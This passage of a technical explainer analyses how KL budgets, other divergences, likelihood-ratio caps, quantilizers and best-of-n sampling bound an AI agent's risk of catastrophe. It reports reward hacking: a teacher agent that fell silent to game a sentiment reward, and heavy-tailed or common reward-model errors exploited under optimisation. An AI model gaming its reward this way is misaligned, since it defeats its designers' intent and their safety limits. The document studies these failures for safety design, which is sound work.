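The construction works whenever each action determines whether the event happens, however many actions lead to the event and however many don't. The data-processing inequality then holds with equality, because all the actions that lead to the event have the same likelihood ratio, and so do all the actions that don't. The total variation, chi-squared and max-divergence limits are exact for the same reason, with p* replaced by the corresponding limit. The Rényi formula is slightly loose because its derivation drops a term.

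Ordinary training could produce this worst case, because the constructed policy has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. If a faulty reward function gave 1 to c and 0 to everything else, an agent that maximised reward under a penalty with λ = 0.19 would have exactly this policy. Most reward errors would not single out catastrophic actions so precisely, and the risk would then be below the limit.

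In the original example no agent could reach 3.5%, because even an agent that always took b would cause the catastrophe only 2% of the time. The budget of 0.1445 nats lets the agent take b with probability at most 0.10, so the agent already has the highest risk the budget allows in that environment. The whole gap between this risk and the 3.5% limit therefore comes from what the designers don't know about the environment. If they knew that its Dobrushin coefficient was 0.02, they could replace the budget with 0.02 × 0.1445 nats, and the limit would fall to 0.204%. Without that knowledge, they have to allow for an action like c.

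### Pinsker, Bretagnolle–Huber and other shortcuts

Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe the exact root as the best general upper bound but "unreadable", and statisticians usually replace it with a simpler formula. The best known is Pinsker's inequality, which states that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. For a single event it gives

p₁ ≤ p₀ + √(D/2)

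In the example, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 26.9%, almost eight times the exact limit. It is this loose because the proof given by Polyanskiy and Wu replaces the second derivative of kl(p, p₀) with respect to p, which measures how sharply the curve bends, with its minimum value, 4. The second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), so this makes little difference near p = 0.5, but at p = 0.0002 the true value is about 5,000. Pinsker's inequality therefore works well for events about as likely as a coin toss and badly for rare ones.

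Ordentlich and Weinberger published a refinement in 2005 that takes the base risk into account. It replaces the 2 in Pinsker's inequality with

φ(p₀) = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (1 − 2p₀)

so that p₁ ≤ p₀ + √(D/φ(p₀)). The factor is 2 when p₀ is one half and 8.52 when p₀ is 0.0002, which brings the limit in the example down to 13.0%. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof that φ(p₀) is the largest factor that works for every p₁. The factor is exact at p₁ = 1 − p₀, which is a long way from the small values of p₁ that matter for a catastrophe.

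The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from 1978, addresses a different weakness. Pinsker's formula allows any risk at all once D reaches 2 nats, whereas

p₁ ≤ p₀ + √(1 − e^(−D))

can stay below 1 for larger budgets. It beats Pinsker's above about 1.6 nats and loses to it below. In the example it allows 36.7%. At 3 nats it allows 97.5%, where the exact root is 43%, so even in its own range it is a poor substitute for solving the equation. A common variant bounds the gap between p₁ and p₀ by 1 − ½e^(−D), and Gerchinovitz and colleagues improve the factor of ½ to e^(−1/e), or about 0.69. At 3 nats this lowers the limit only to 96.6%.

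A better approximation comes from a formula with an adjustable number t, which can take any positive value:

p₁ ≤ [D + ln(1 + p₀(e^t − 1))] / t

The best value of t gives the exact root, and any other value gives a valid but higher limit. In the example, t = 5 gives 3.47%. Fixing t at ln(1/p₀) removes the need to search for the best value and leads to Fano-type inequalities, which give a limit of 9.8% in the example.

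| Limit for D = 0.1445 nats | p₀ = 0.0002 | p₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact root | 3.5% | 76.2% |
| Fano-type, t = ln(1/p₀) | 9.8% | 79.3% |
| Refined Pinsker | 13.0% | 76.9% |
| Pinsker | 26.9% | 76.9% |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 36.7% | 86.7% |

The shortcuts are useful for manipulating formulas by hand in proofs. A designer who wants a number for a particular event has no reason to use them. Judging KL constraints by Pinsker's inequality alone makes them seem much weaker than they are.

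### One budget covers every event

The derivation requires only that E be a set of outcomes, so a single budget limits the probability of every event at once. Designers can write down the rule for these limits before anyone has thought of a particular disaster. With a budget of 0.1445 nats, a base risk of 0.02% gives a limit of 3.5%, a base risk of 2% gives a limit of 13.2%, and a base risk of 50% gives a limit of 76.2%. Calculating the limit for a particular event requires an estimate of its base risk.

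Covering many events at once does not weaken the limit on any of them. A researcher who runs statistical tests on a hundred hypotheses has to tighten the standard for each, because each test can go wrong by chance. The limit needs no such correction, because the inequality is a fact about two probability distributions and holds for all their events.

An agent also cannot use the budget afresh for each disaster, because raising the probability of one disaster to its individual limit uses up the whole budget. Suppose there are 100 different catastrophes, at most one of which can happen, and the operators cause each with probability 0.0002. The limit on each one is 3.5%. "One of the 100 happens" is also an event, with a base risk of 2%, so its limit is 13.2%. Adding up the 100 individual limits would instead give 346%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

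Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend the inequality to averages over many pairs of distributions, each with its own event. This suits an agent that faces many different situations. If each situation has its own reference distribution and its own version of the disaster, the average agent risk and the average base risk satisfy

kl(average p₁, average p₀) ≤ average KL(π||β)

In the earlier example where only the agent could see the valve, the agent's divergence from the operators averaged 0.042 nats. With a base risk of 0.0002, the average inequality limits the agent risk to 1.3%, and the actual risk is 1%. This limit applies only to the average, so a designer who cares separately about the risk when the valve is open has to use the divergence for that situation, which is 1.61 nats.

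### Harm scores between 0 and 1

Many harms are matters of degree. A power failure may affect one street or a whole country, so defining it as an event requires choosing a threshold. The limit also applies to any score h between 0 and 1 for the harm in each outcome, with p₁ and p₀ replaced by the average scores under the agent and the reference.

The proof uses an imaginary coin, tossed after the outcome is known, that lands on "yes" with probability h, the outcome's score. An outcome with a score of 0.3 produces "yes" 30% of the time, and the overall probability of "yes" equals the average score. The toss is one more channel applied to the outcome, so the two-outcome inequality holds for it. Gerchinovitz and colleagues credit the result for KL divergence to a 2019 paper by Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz and extend it to all f-divergences. Bongole and colleagues use the same method to obtain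 both a lower and an upper limit.

In the running example, suppose that action a now causes a minor outage one time in a hundred. The outage has a harm score of 0.05, and the catastrophe has a harm score of 1. The average harm is 0.000695 with the operators and 0.00245 with the agent. The KL budget of 0.1445 nats limits the agent's average harm to 0.0450, and the cap of 10 on the likelihood ratio limits it to 0.00695. The limit from the ratio cap is no longer exact, because some of the operators' harm comes from a, which the agent takes less often than they do.

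The coin adds noise of its own, so a designer who knows how the scores are distributed under the reference can do better. Polyanskiy and Wu show that for any score

(average under π − average under β)² ≤ χ² × variance under β

In the example, this limits the average harm to 0.0142, compared with 0.0245 if the chi-squared limit is applied to the coin. For an event, the variance is p₀(1 − p₀), so the formula reduces to the earlier one. The KL limit improves similarly if we take the formula with the adjustable t and replace 1 + p₀(e^t − 1) with the average of e^(th) under the reference. With t = 5, this lowers the KL limit from 0.0450 to 0.0353.

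Averages can hide the worst cases, so Bongole and colleagues use conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. They prove that learning algorithms can't avoid a certain level of tail loss, but the upper limit gives a corresponding guarantee for a constrained agent. In the original example, if the catastrophe scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average score over the worst 5% of cases is 0.004 for the operators and 0.04 for the agent, while the KL budget would allow 0.69.

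*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) also uses bounded scores, but it applies a KL limit to a different pair of distributions, the real effects of each action and the effects that a world model predicts. It scores social states by a measure of welfare that has a minimum and a maximum. The paper proves that if the divergence is small enough for every state and action, a planner can compute a policy whose long-run welfare is within ε of the best possible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε set to a tenth of the possible range of welfare, the divergence must stay below about 0.0000001 nats, which is a severe requirement. A limit on actions gives a much weaker guarantee, since it only relates the agent's results to the reference's, but it does not require an accurate model of society.

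The coin argument applies to a harm measured in other units only if the harm has a known maximum. Suppose an accident can cost at most a million dollars and the operators lose $200 on average. Dividing by the maximum gives a base score of 0.0002, so an agent within 0.1445 nats of the operators can lose at most $34,600 on average. If the maximum were a billion dollars and the operators' average loss were the same, the limit in dollars would be far higher, because the agent could put a little extra probability on a very expensive accident. When a harm has no known maximum, the chi-squared formula still gives a limit, provided the harm has a finite variance under the reference.

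## How loose the limit is for rare catastrophes

For a disaster that could kill many people, designers would want a base risk far below the 0.0002 of the running example. But even if the operators cause the disaster only once in a million runs, a KL budget of 1 nat lets the agent cause it in up to 9.5% of runs, about 95,000 times as often. The table gives the limit on the agent risk for other budgets and base risks. Each entry is the larger root of kl(p₁, p₀) = D.

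| KL budget | p₀ = 10⁻³ | p₀ = 10⁻⁶ | p₀ = 10⁻⁹ | p₀ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% | 0.47% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% | 20% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 76% | 52% | 39% |

The budget no longer limits the probability of a catastrophe once it reaches ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the base risk. This is 6.9 nats for a base risk of one in a thousand, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. If the operators cause the catastrophe in one run in a million, an agent that reproduces only those runs causes it every time. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that a distribution conditioned on an event has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/p₀) from the original, so a budget of 13.8 nats permits this agent.

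### The logarithmic law

A short derivation shows why a lower base risk helps so little. The divergence between the two coins can be rearranged as

kl(p₁, p₀) = p₁ ln(1/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln(1/(1 − p₀)) − H(p₁)

where H(p₁) = −p₁ ln p₁ − (1 − p₁) ln(1 − p₁) is the entropy of the agent's coin. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most ln 2. Since the whole expression is at most D, it follows that p₁ ln(1/p₀) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

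p₁ ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀)

This is a slightly simplified form of the Fano-type limit in the previous section. For a base risk of one in a million, it gives 41.2% at 5 nats, which is almost exact, and 12.3% at 1 nat. It is loose for small budgets because the entropy is then far below the ln 2 that the formula assumes. At 0.1 nats, it gives 5.7%, while the exact limit is 1.2%.

The base risk enters the formula only through its logarithm. Lowering the risk from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the denominator, so a reference that is a million times safer only halves the limit on the probability of catastrophe.

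The limit is loose for rare catastrophes because the KL divergence averages the log-likelihood ratio over the agent's actions. Suppose operators take a catastrophic action with probability 10⁻⁶ and the agent takes it with probability 1%. The log-likelihood ratio for that action is 9.2 nats, which is strong evidence that the agent, not an operator, is acting. But the agent takes the action in only 1% of draws, and the other 99% look almost exactly like the operators' behaviour, so the KL divergence is only 0.082 nats. If the operators' probability were a thousand times lower, at 10⁻⁹, the log-likelihood ratio would rise to 16.1 nats, but the KL divergence would rise by only 0.069 nats, to 0.151.

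Designers can also start from the highest agent risk they would accept and work out the budget. When both probabilities are small and the agent risk is r times the base risk,

kl(p₁, p₀) ≈ p₀ (r ln r − r + 1)

so the budget has to shrink in proportion to the base risk. For p₀ = 10⁻⁶ the figures are as follows.

| Highest acceptable agent risk | KL budget in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.0002% (2 × base risk) | 0.0000004 |
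| 0.001% (10 × base risk) | 0.000014 |
| 0.01% | 0.00036 |
| 0.1% | 0.0059 |
| 1% | 0.082 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |

A budget of 0.000014 nats would barely let the agent improve on the operators. If the operators take some harmless action half the time, the agent could take it at most 50.3% of the time.

### Rare events under other divergences

The next table repeats the calculation for several divergences, each with a budget of 0.1. How strict that budget is depends on the divergence, so the useful comparison is along each row, as the event becomes rarer. The Rényi rows include the term that the simple formula omits.

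| Divergence, budget 0.1 | p₀ = 10⁻³ | p₀ = 10⁻⁶ | p₀ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| KL(π‖β) | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.1% | 0.033% | 0.0010% |
| Chi-squared | 1.1% | 0.032% | 0.0010% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.21% | 0.00041% | 0.0000008% |

If an event's base risk is a thousand times lower, the limit on its probability hardly changes under total variation. Under chi-squared or Rényi divergence of order 2, the limit falls with the square root of the base risk, so it is about 32 times lower. At order 10 it is about 500 times lower. A cap on the likelihood ratio, the subject of the next section, would lower it by the full factor of a thousand.

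Statisticians ran into the same problem when they asked how wrong an approximate model could be about rare failures. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) observes that the duality formula behind tight bounds on ordinary probabilities is not useful for rare events, and uses Rényi divergences instead. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events* picks the best order for each event, which can only tighten the limit, although the limit still becomes trivial if the two distributions are too far apart. The definition of the divergence varies between papers, so it is worth checking before borrowing numbers. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) divides the divergence by its order, so 0.1 at order 10 in that paper is 1 nat here.

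Divergences such as chi-squared give tighter limits on the probability of a catastrophe than KL divergence does because they rule out more agents. Raising the probability of a catastrophic action from 10⁻⁶ to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Raising the probability of a harmless action by the same amount gives the same divergences, so a strict chi-squared limit also blocks most of the useful behaviour that the operators almost never show.

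### Whether a KL constraint keeps bad outcomes very unlikely

Cohen and colleagues write that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference, KL regularisation "ensures they remain very unlikely". The claim is correct for outcomes that are impossible under the reference, and could be stronger, since they stay impossible under any finite KL budget.

A limit on an agent's KL divergence from a reference policy keeps merely rare outcomes unlikely only when the limit is very small. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave agents KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole episode. With 10 nats, an agent can guarantee any event that occurs in at least one in 22,026 episodes under the reference policy. A budget of 20 nats lowers that threshold to about one in 485 million.

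One argument for KL divergence is that some other measures barely react when an agent takes up an action the reference almost never takes. Raising an action's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, about eight times the total variation distance. But 0.082 nats is still small for a 1% chance of catastrophe, and most practical limits would allow it.

### Optimising under a total variation limit

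Under a total variation limit, an optimiser increases the probability of only those actions that are optimal for its objective. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a limit on whole sequences of actions.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some action gained probability without being optimal. Then some sequence of actions that starts with it also gained probability. Now move a tiny probability ε from that sequence to one that starts with an optimal action and continues optimally. Removing ε from the first sequence brings the agent closer to the reference by ε, and adding it to the second takes the agent further away by at most ε, so the agent stays within its limit. Its expected score rises, which is impossible if it was already the maximum.

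The theorem holds even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If the objective is wrong and gives a catastrophic action the highest score, the agent moves the full δ of probability that the limit allows from the lowest-scoring actions to the catastrophic one. Its risk of catastrophe is then p₀ + δ, the maximum under the total variation limit.

### When an optimiser would approach the KL limit

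An agent under a KL budget can behave very differently from one under a total variation limit. Suppose a faulty objective gives a score of 1 to a catastrophic action c, 0.9 to a harmless action d and 0 to everything else. The operators take c with probability one in a million and d with probability one in ten. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the best-scoring agent keeps the probability of d at 10% and raises the probability of c to about 10%.

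The best-scoring policy under a KL budget has the same form as under a KL penalty, with λ chosen so that the agent uses the whole budget. The results depend heavily on the budget.

| KL budget | Probability of d | Probability of catastrophe | Limit on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 26% | 0.00029% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 69% | 0.00096% | 9.5% |
| 3 nats | 91% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 5 nats | 71% | 29% | 41% |

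With a limit of 1 nat, the agent causes the catastrophe about ten times in a million, although the limit would allow 9.5%. The agent mostly moves towards d because the operators already take it often, so raising the score this way uses less of the limit. Always taking d uses only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Beyond that, the agent can raise its score only by taking c, which scores slightly higher, and the risk climbs steeply. An agent can therefore look safe under one limit and be dangerous under a limit three times as large.

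An optimiser gets close to the limit only if its objective scores the catastrophe above the alternatives and it has more budget than it can usefully apply to common behaviour. It must also be able to identify which of its actions lead to the catastrophe, and those actions must do so reliably. If an agent departs from the reference for reasons unrelated to the catastrophe, its risk stays near the base risk however much of the budget it uses.

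Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to expect these conditions in very capable agents. In their model, an agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes that only approximates what the designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent tends to bring about catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence at pursuing the wrong objective. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acted at random would struggle even to produce a code change that anyone would accept.

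They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This is encouraging for constraints in general, but it doesn't establish what KL budget would be safe, since a capable agent can achieve a lot with a small budget.

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show an optimiser using its budget in this concentrated way. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a separate sentiment model rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats per episode, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With 10 nats, the agent used almost the whole budget on silence but couldn't produce it reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat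 agent's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

A silent teacher put nobody at risk, and the agents could not cause a real disaster. But they used the KL budget for behaviour that the flawed reward scored highly, and the KL limit gives the least protection in that case.

### KL values measured after fine-tuning

Some published measurements are far below 10 nats. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They measured its KL divergence from the reference model on a standard set of problems. The values ranged from 0.0029 for their method to 0.0071 for a method that sampled 16 answers per problem to find a good one.

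The limits these numbers give depend on whether they measure divergence per answer or per token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) defines the divergence for a whole text as the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. If 0.0071 is the value for a whole answer, the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million event is 0.12%. If it is an average per token and an answer has 500 tokens, the total is 3.55 nats and the limit is 30%.

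The same sum applies to token-level thresholds, so a small limit per token can still allow a large total divergence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studies text produced by switching between two models. If the text comes from the first model only where the two diverge by at most ε at the next token, and from the second everywhere else, its total divergence from the second model is at most ε times the average number of tokens from the first. With ε = 0.01 nats and an average of 1,000 such tokens, the limit is 10 nats, which would allow a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the second model to have a 76% chance.

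An average over test problems can also hide a few prompts on which the model behaves very differently. Even if 0.0071 nats is the average for whole answers, the divergence could be 7.1 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. On that prompt, the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million event would be 56%.

### Heavy tails and unbounded harm

Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, a reward or harm may have no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL budget may then fail to limit the average reward or harm at all.

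The reward that the agent maximises can be split into the true utility and an error. The important property of the error is how often it is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Insurance losses are often modelled as heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

The paper's first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. For any target average, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some distribution within the limit reaches the target. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Since the values above the threshold are all larger than t, this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the reference probability of exceeding t.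 With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose a reward is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference distribution, which gives an average of 1.5. The reward then exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ draws from the reference. An agent whose reward exceeds a million once in 10,000 draws has an average reward of about 151 and a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. If its reward instead exceeds a billion once in ten million draws, the average is the same and the divergence is only 0.0000045 nats. For a fixed probability under the agent, the KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer under the reference, while the average reward grows in proportion to the event's reward.

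By contrast, the paper proves that limiting the KL divergence also limits the average of a light-tailed quantity, and that this average approaches the reference average as the divergence goes to zero. Together, the two results show, as the paper's main conclusion, that some policies close to the reference get arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the reference if the true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed.

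Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by adjusting the probability of each complete text according to its reward alone. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the data-processing inequality holds with equality, and the divergence over texts equals the divergence over rewards.

Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, perhaps with some real benefit. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. Under a cap, an agent can make its rare exploits of the reward more extreme and stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall. Once the exploits account for most of the average reward, the quality of ordinary responses hardly affects it.

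"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports mostly reassuring results from tests on two open reward models. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one, Starling 7B, also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. The tests also included a search for sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. An optimiser would have little reason to do this, although the same divergence would allow a one-in-a-million catastrophe to happen 97% of the time.

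Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility, but they expect real errors to violate independence. They suggest that a lack of independence explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality fell as optimisation against a reward model continued.

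The first theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, and its most worrying application for safety replaces the reward with harm. If the harm from the operators' behaviour is heavy-tailed, no KL budget above zero limits the agent's average harm. If the reward in the numerical example is instead a loss in thousands of dollars, the operators lose $1,500 on average, and an agent within 0.003 nats of them could lose about $151,000 on average. Higher thresholds can make the agent's average loss arbitrarily large.

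The earlier KL formula for harm scores fails for the same reason. It uses the average of e^(th) under the reference, and that average is infinite for every positive t when the harm is heavy-tailed. The chi-squared formula still works because it uses the variance, which is 0.75 here. A chi-squared budget of 0.1 would keep the average loss within about $270 of the operators' average.

No real loss is infinite, and a model with a limited text length has only finitely many possible outputs, so Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. If the harm has a maximum, the limit is finite again, but it is loose when that maximum is very high.

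Designers can also bound the reward, which removes the agent's incentive to chase extreme scores. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Ruinous losses could still happen, and the KL budget would still permit them.

### Rare benefits cost the same as rare harms

The two-outcome inequality also applies to events people want. Suppose the operators solve a research problem once in a million attempts, and the designers want an agent that solves it half the time. The agent needs a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and a budget that large would also allow it to cause a one-in-a-million catastrophe half the time.

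Rao and colleagues use the inequality for this purpose. If a model solves a problem once in N attempts, they show that raising its success rate to η requires a divergence of roughly

η ln N − H(η)

where H is again the entropy of a coin. For a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts, reaching 50% takes at least 0.73 nats. They see this as a cost of training on answers that the model rarely finds, because large changes to the model can make training unstable.

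The 6.2-nat limit applies to the solution and the catastrophe together. The probability that at least one of them happens starts at two in a million, and the limit allows the agent to raise it to about 53%. An agent that uses all 6.2 nats on solving the problem has almost none left to make the catastrophe more likely. But the objective, not the limit, determines which of the two the agent pursues, and errors in the objective were the reason for having a limit.

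A smaller improvement needs a smaller limit, but even that limit is loose for rare disasters. Raising a success rate from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.51 nats, which allows the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to rise to 5.2%. Designers who want any large improvement have to accept weak protection against rare disasters or find another way to tell good departures from bad ones.

Real successes are hardest to tell from false ones when the behaviour is rare. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to recheck answers that an automatic verifier had marked as correct. On problems where the model needed only two attempts to produce both a passing and a failing answer, 28% of the approved answers were wrong. The share rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. In that last group, two language models acting as judges found errors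 in only 24% and 13% of the approved answers. In this experiment, the rarer an apparent success was, the more likely it was to be a verifier error. A larger KL budget lets an agent reach rarer successes, but also the behaviour that its designers are least able to judge.

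## Capping the likelihood ratio

Unlike a KL budget, which limits an average over actions, a cap on the likelihood ratio limits each action separately. With a cap of r, the agent may not take any action with more than r times the probability that the reference gives it:

π(a) ≤ r × β(a) for every action a

The max-divergence formula, with r in place of e^D, extends the cap to every event:

p₁ ≤ r × p₀

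If the operators cause a catastrophe in one run in a million, an agent with a cap of 10 causes it in at most ten runs in a million. The cap also keeps the agent's KL divergence from the operators to at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but a KL limit of 2.30 nats alone would allow a risk of up to 20%.

No weaker rule keeps the agent's risk at or below r × p₀ in every environment. If the agent takes even one action more than r times as often as the reference does, its risk exceeds r × p₀ in an environment where only that action causes the catastrophe.

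### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

A quantilizer ranks the available actions by estimated utility and keeps them from the top down until they account for a fraction q of the reference's probability. If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each. The table shows the calculation for five plans with q = 0.1.

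| Plan | Estimated utility | Reference probability | Part kept | Quantilizer's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average estimated utility is 3.82 for the reference and 7.20 for the quantilizer. A maximiser would reach 10 by always choosing plan 1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100.

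The agent in the running example is also a 0.1-quantilizer. Its objective ranks b above a, so it keeps all of b's 0.01 probability and only 0.09 of a's 0.99. Dividing by 0.1 gives its probabilities of 0.10 for b and 0.90 for a.

MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, and that plan might score highly under a badly specified objective. People almost never choose such a plan, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would seldom choose it either.

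### Three theorems about quantilizers

The likelihood ratio is at most 1/q because the quantilizer divides the probabilities it keeps by q to make them add up to 1. The ratio is exactly 1/q for an action kept whole, at most 1/q for the action at the cut, and zero for the rest.

A quantilizer also limits the average of any cost that is never negative:

average cost under π = Σ π(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q) × cost(a) = (average cost under β) / q

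A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's average cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the cost is and it has no maximum. In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, the operators lost $1,500 on average and no KL budget limited the agent's loss. A cap of 10 limits the agent's average loss to $15,000. The highest average loss actually possible under that cap is only about $3,230, the average over the costliest tenth of the operators' behaviour.

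Finally, no policy under the same cap has a higher average estimated utility. Let Q be the quantilizer, S any other policy that obeys the cap, U(a) the estimated utility of action a, and u the utility at the cut, which is 6 in the table. Above the cut, Q gives each action the highest probability the cap allows, so Q(a) − S(a) is zero or positive. Below the cut, Q gives each action nothing, so the difference is zero or negative. In both cases it has the same sign as U(a) − u or is zero, so

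Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − u) ≥ 0

The terms with u cancel because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The remaining difference, the average utility of Q minus that of S, is therefore at least zero.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, combines these results into a guarantee on the agent's true performance. Suppose the estimated utility leaves out a hidden cost, and the designers know only that it averages at most 0.2 for the reference. In the worst case, all of it falls on the action with the highest likelihood ratio, so the agent's average hidden cost can reach 0.2/q. Subtracting that from the agent's average estimated utility gives the guaranteed performance. The figures for the five plans are as follows:

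| q | Cap on the ratio | Estimated utility | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.60 | 5.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.20 | 5.20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10.00 | −10.00 |

The best choice here is q = 0.2, or q = 0.5 if the hidden cost could average 1. Following Taylor, Carey proves that no policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer when the hidden part of the utility can be very bad but never good.

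Carey also points out that some methods of combining imitation with optimisation have no guarantee. One always picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of utility and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has zero probability under the reference distribution, so the likelihood ratio of the chosen action is infinite.

### Best-of-n sampling

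Developers of language models often use a ratio cap without intending to. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. The program can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's probability in one draw. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, and

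p₁ ≤ n × p₀

In the running example, action b appears at least once in 9.6% of sets of ten draws. If the reward model always scores b highest, the risk is 0.191%, just below the limit of 0.2%.

A program can approximate a quantilizer in the same way, for example by drawing 1,000 responses and choosing at random among the 100 best. Each draw has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, so the ratio is at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Best-of-10 has the same cap but is a slightly weaker optimiser. If no scores tie, its answer ranks on average at the 91st percentile of the reference's responses, compared with the 95th for an exact 0.1-quantilizer.

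The reward model affects the world only by picking one of n responses that the reference has already produced. That choice conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, or 4 bits when n is 16, however sophisticated or faulty the reward model is.

Best-of-n can still go badly wrong when the reward model's errors are common. If one response in a hundred exploits an error that earns it the highest score, best-of-100 returns such a response 63% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n as vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. The paper's method subtracts a penalty from the score of responses that look atypical. This can improve the choice, but it doesn't change the limit of n × p₀, which holds for any scoring rule.

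### Guarantees for generative models

Three recent proposals use limits of this kind for different purposes, each with its own reference. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses one to limit copying. To establish infringement, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. For each copyrighted work, the reference is therefore a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model is k-near access-free on a prompt if, for every work, its divergence from the safe model is at most k. With max-divergence measured in bits, no response is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. A model trained without access to a novel is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it, so a near access-free model with a small k is also very unlikely to do so.

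To build such a model, developers can train two models on separate halves of the data, with each work in only one half. They then give each response a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. If these smaller probabilities add up to 0.5, scaling them to add up to 1 makes each response at most twice as likely as under either model. At least one of the two models never saw the work in question, so k is 1 bit.

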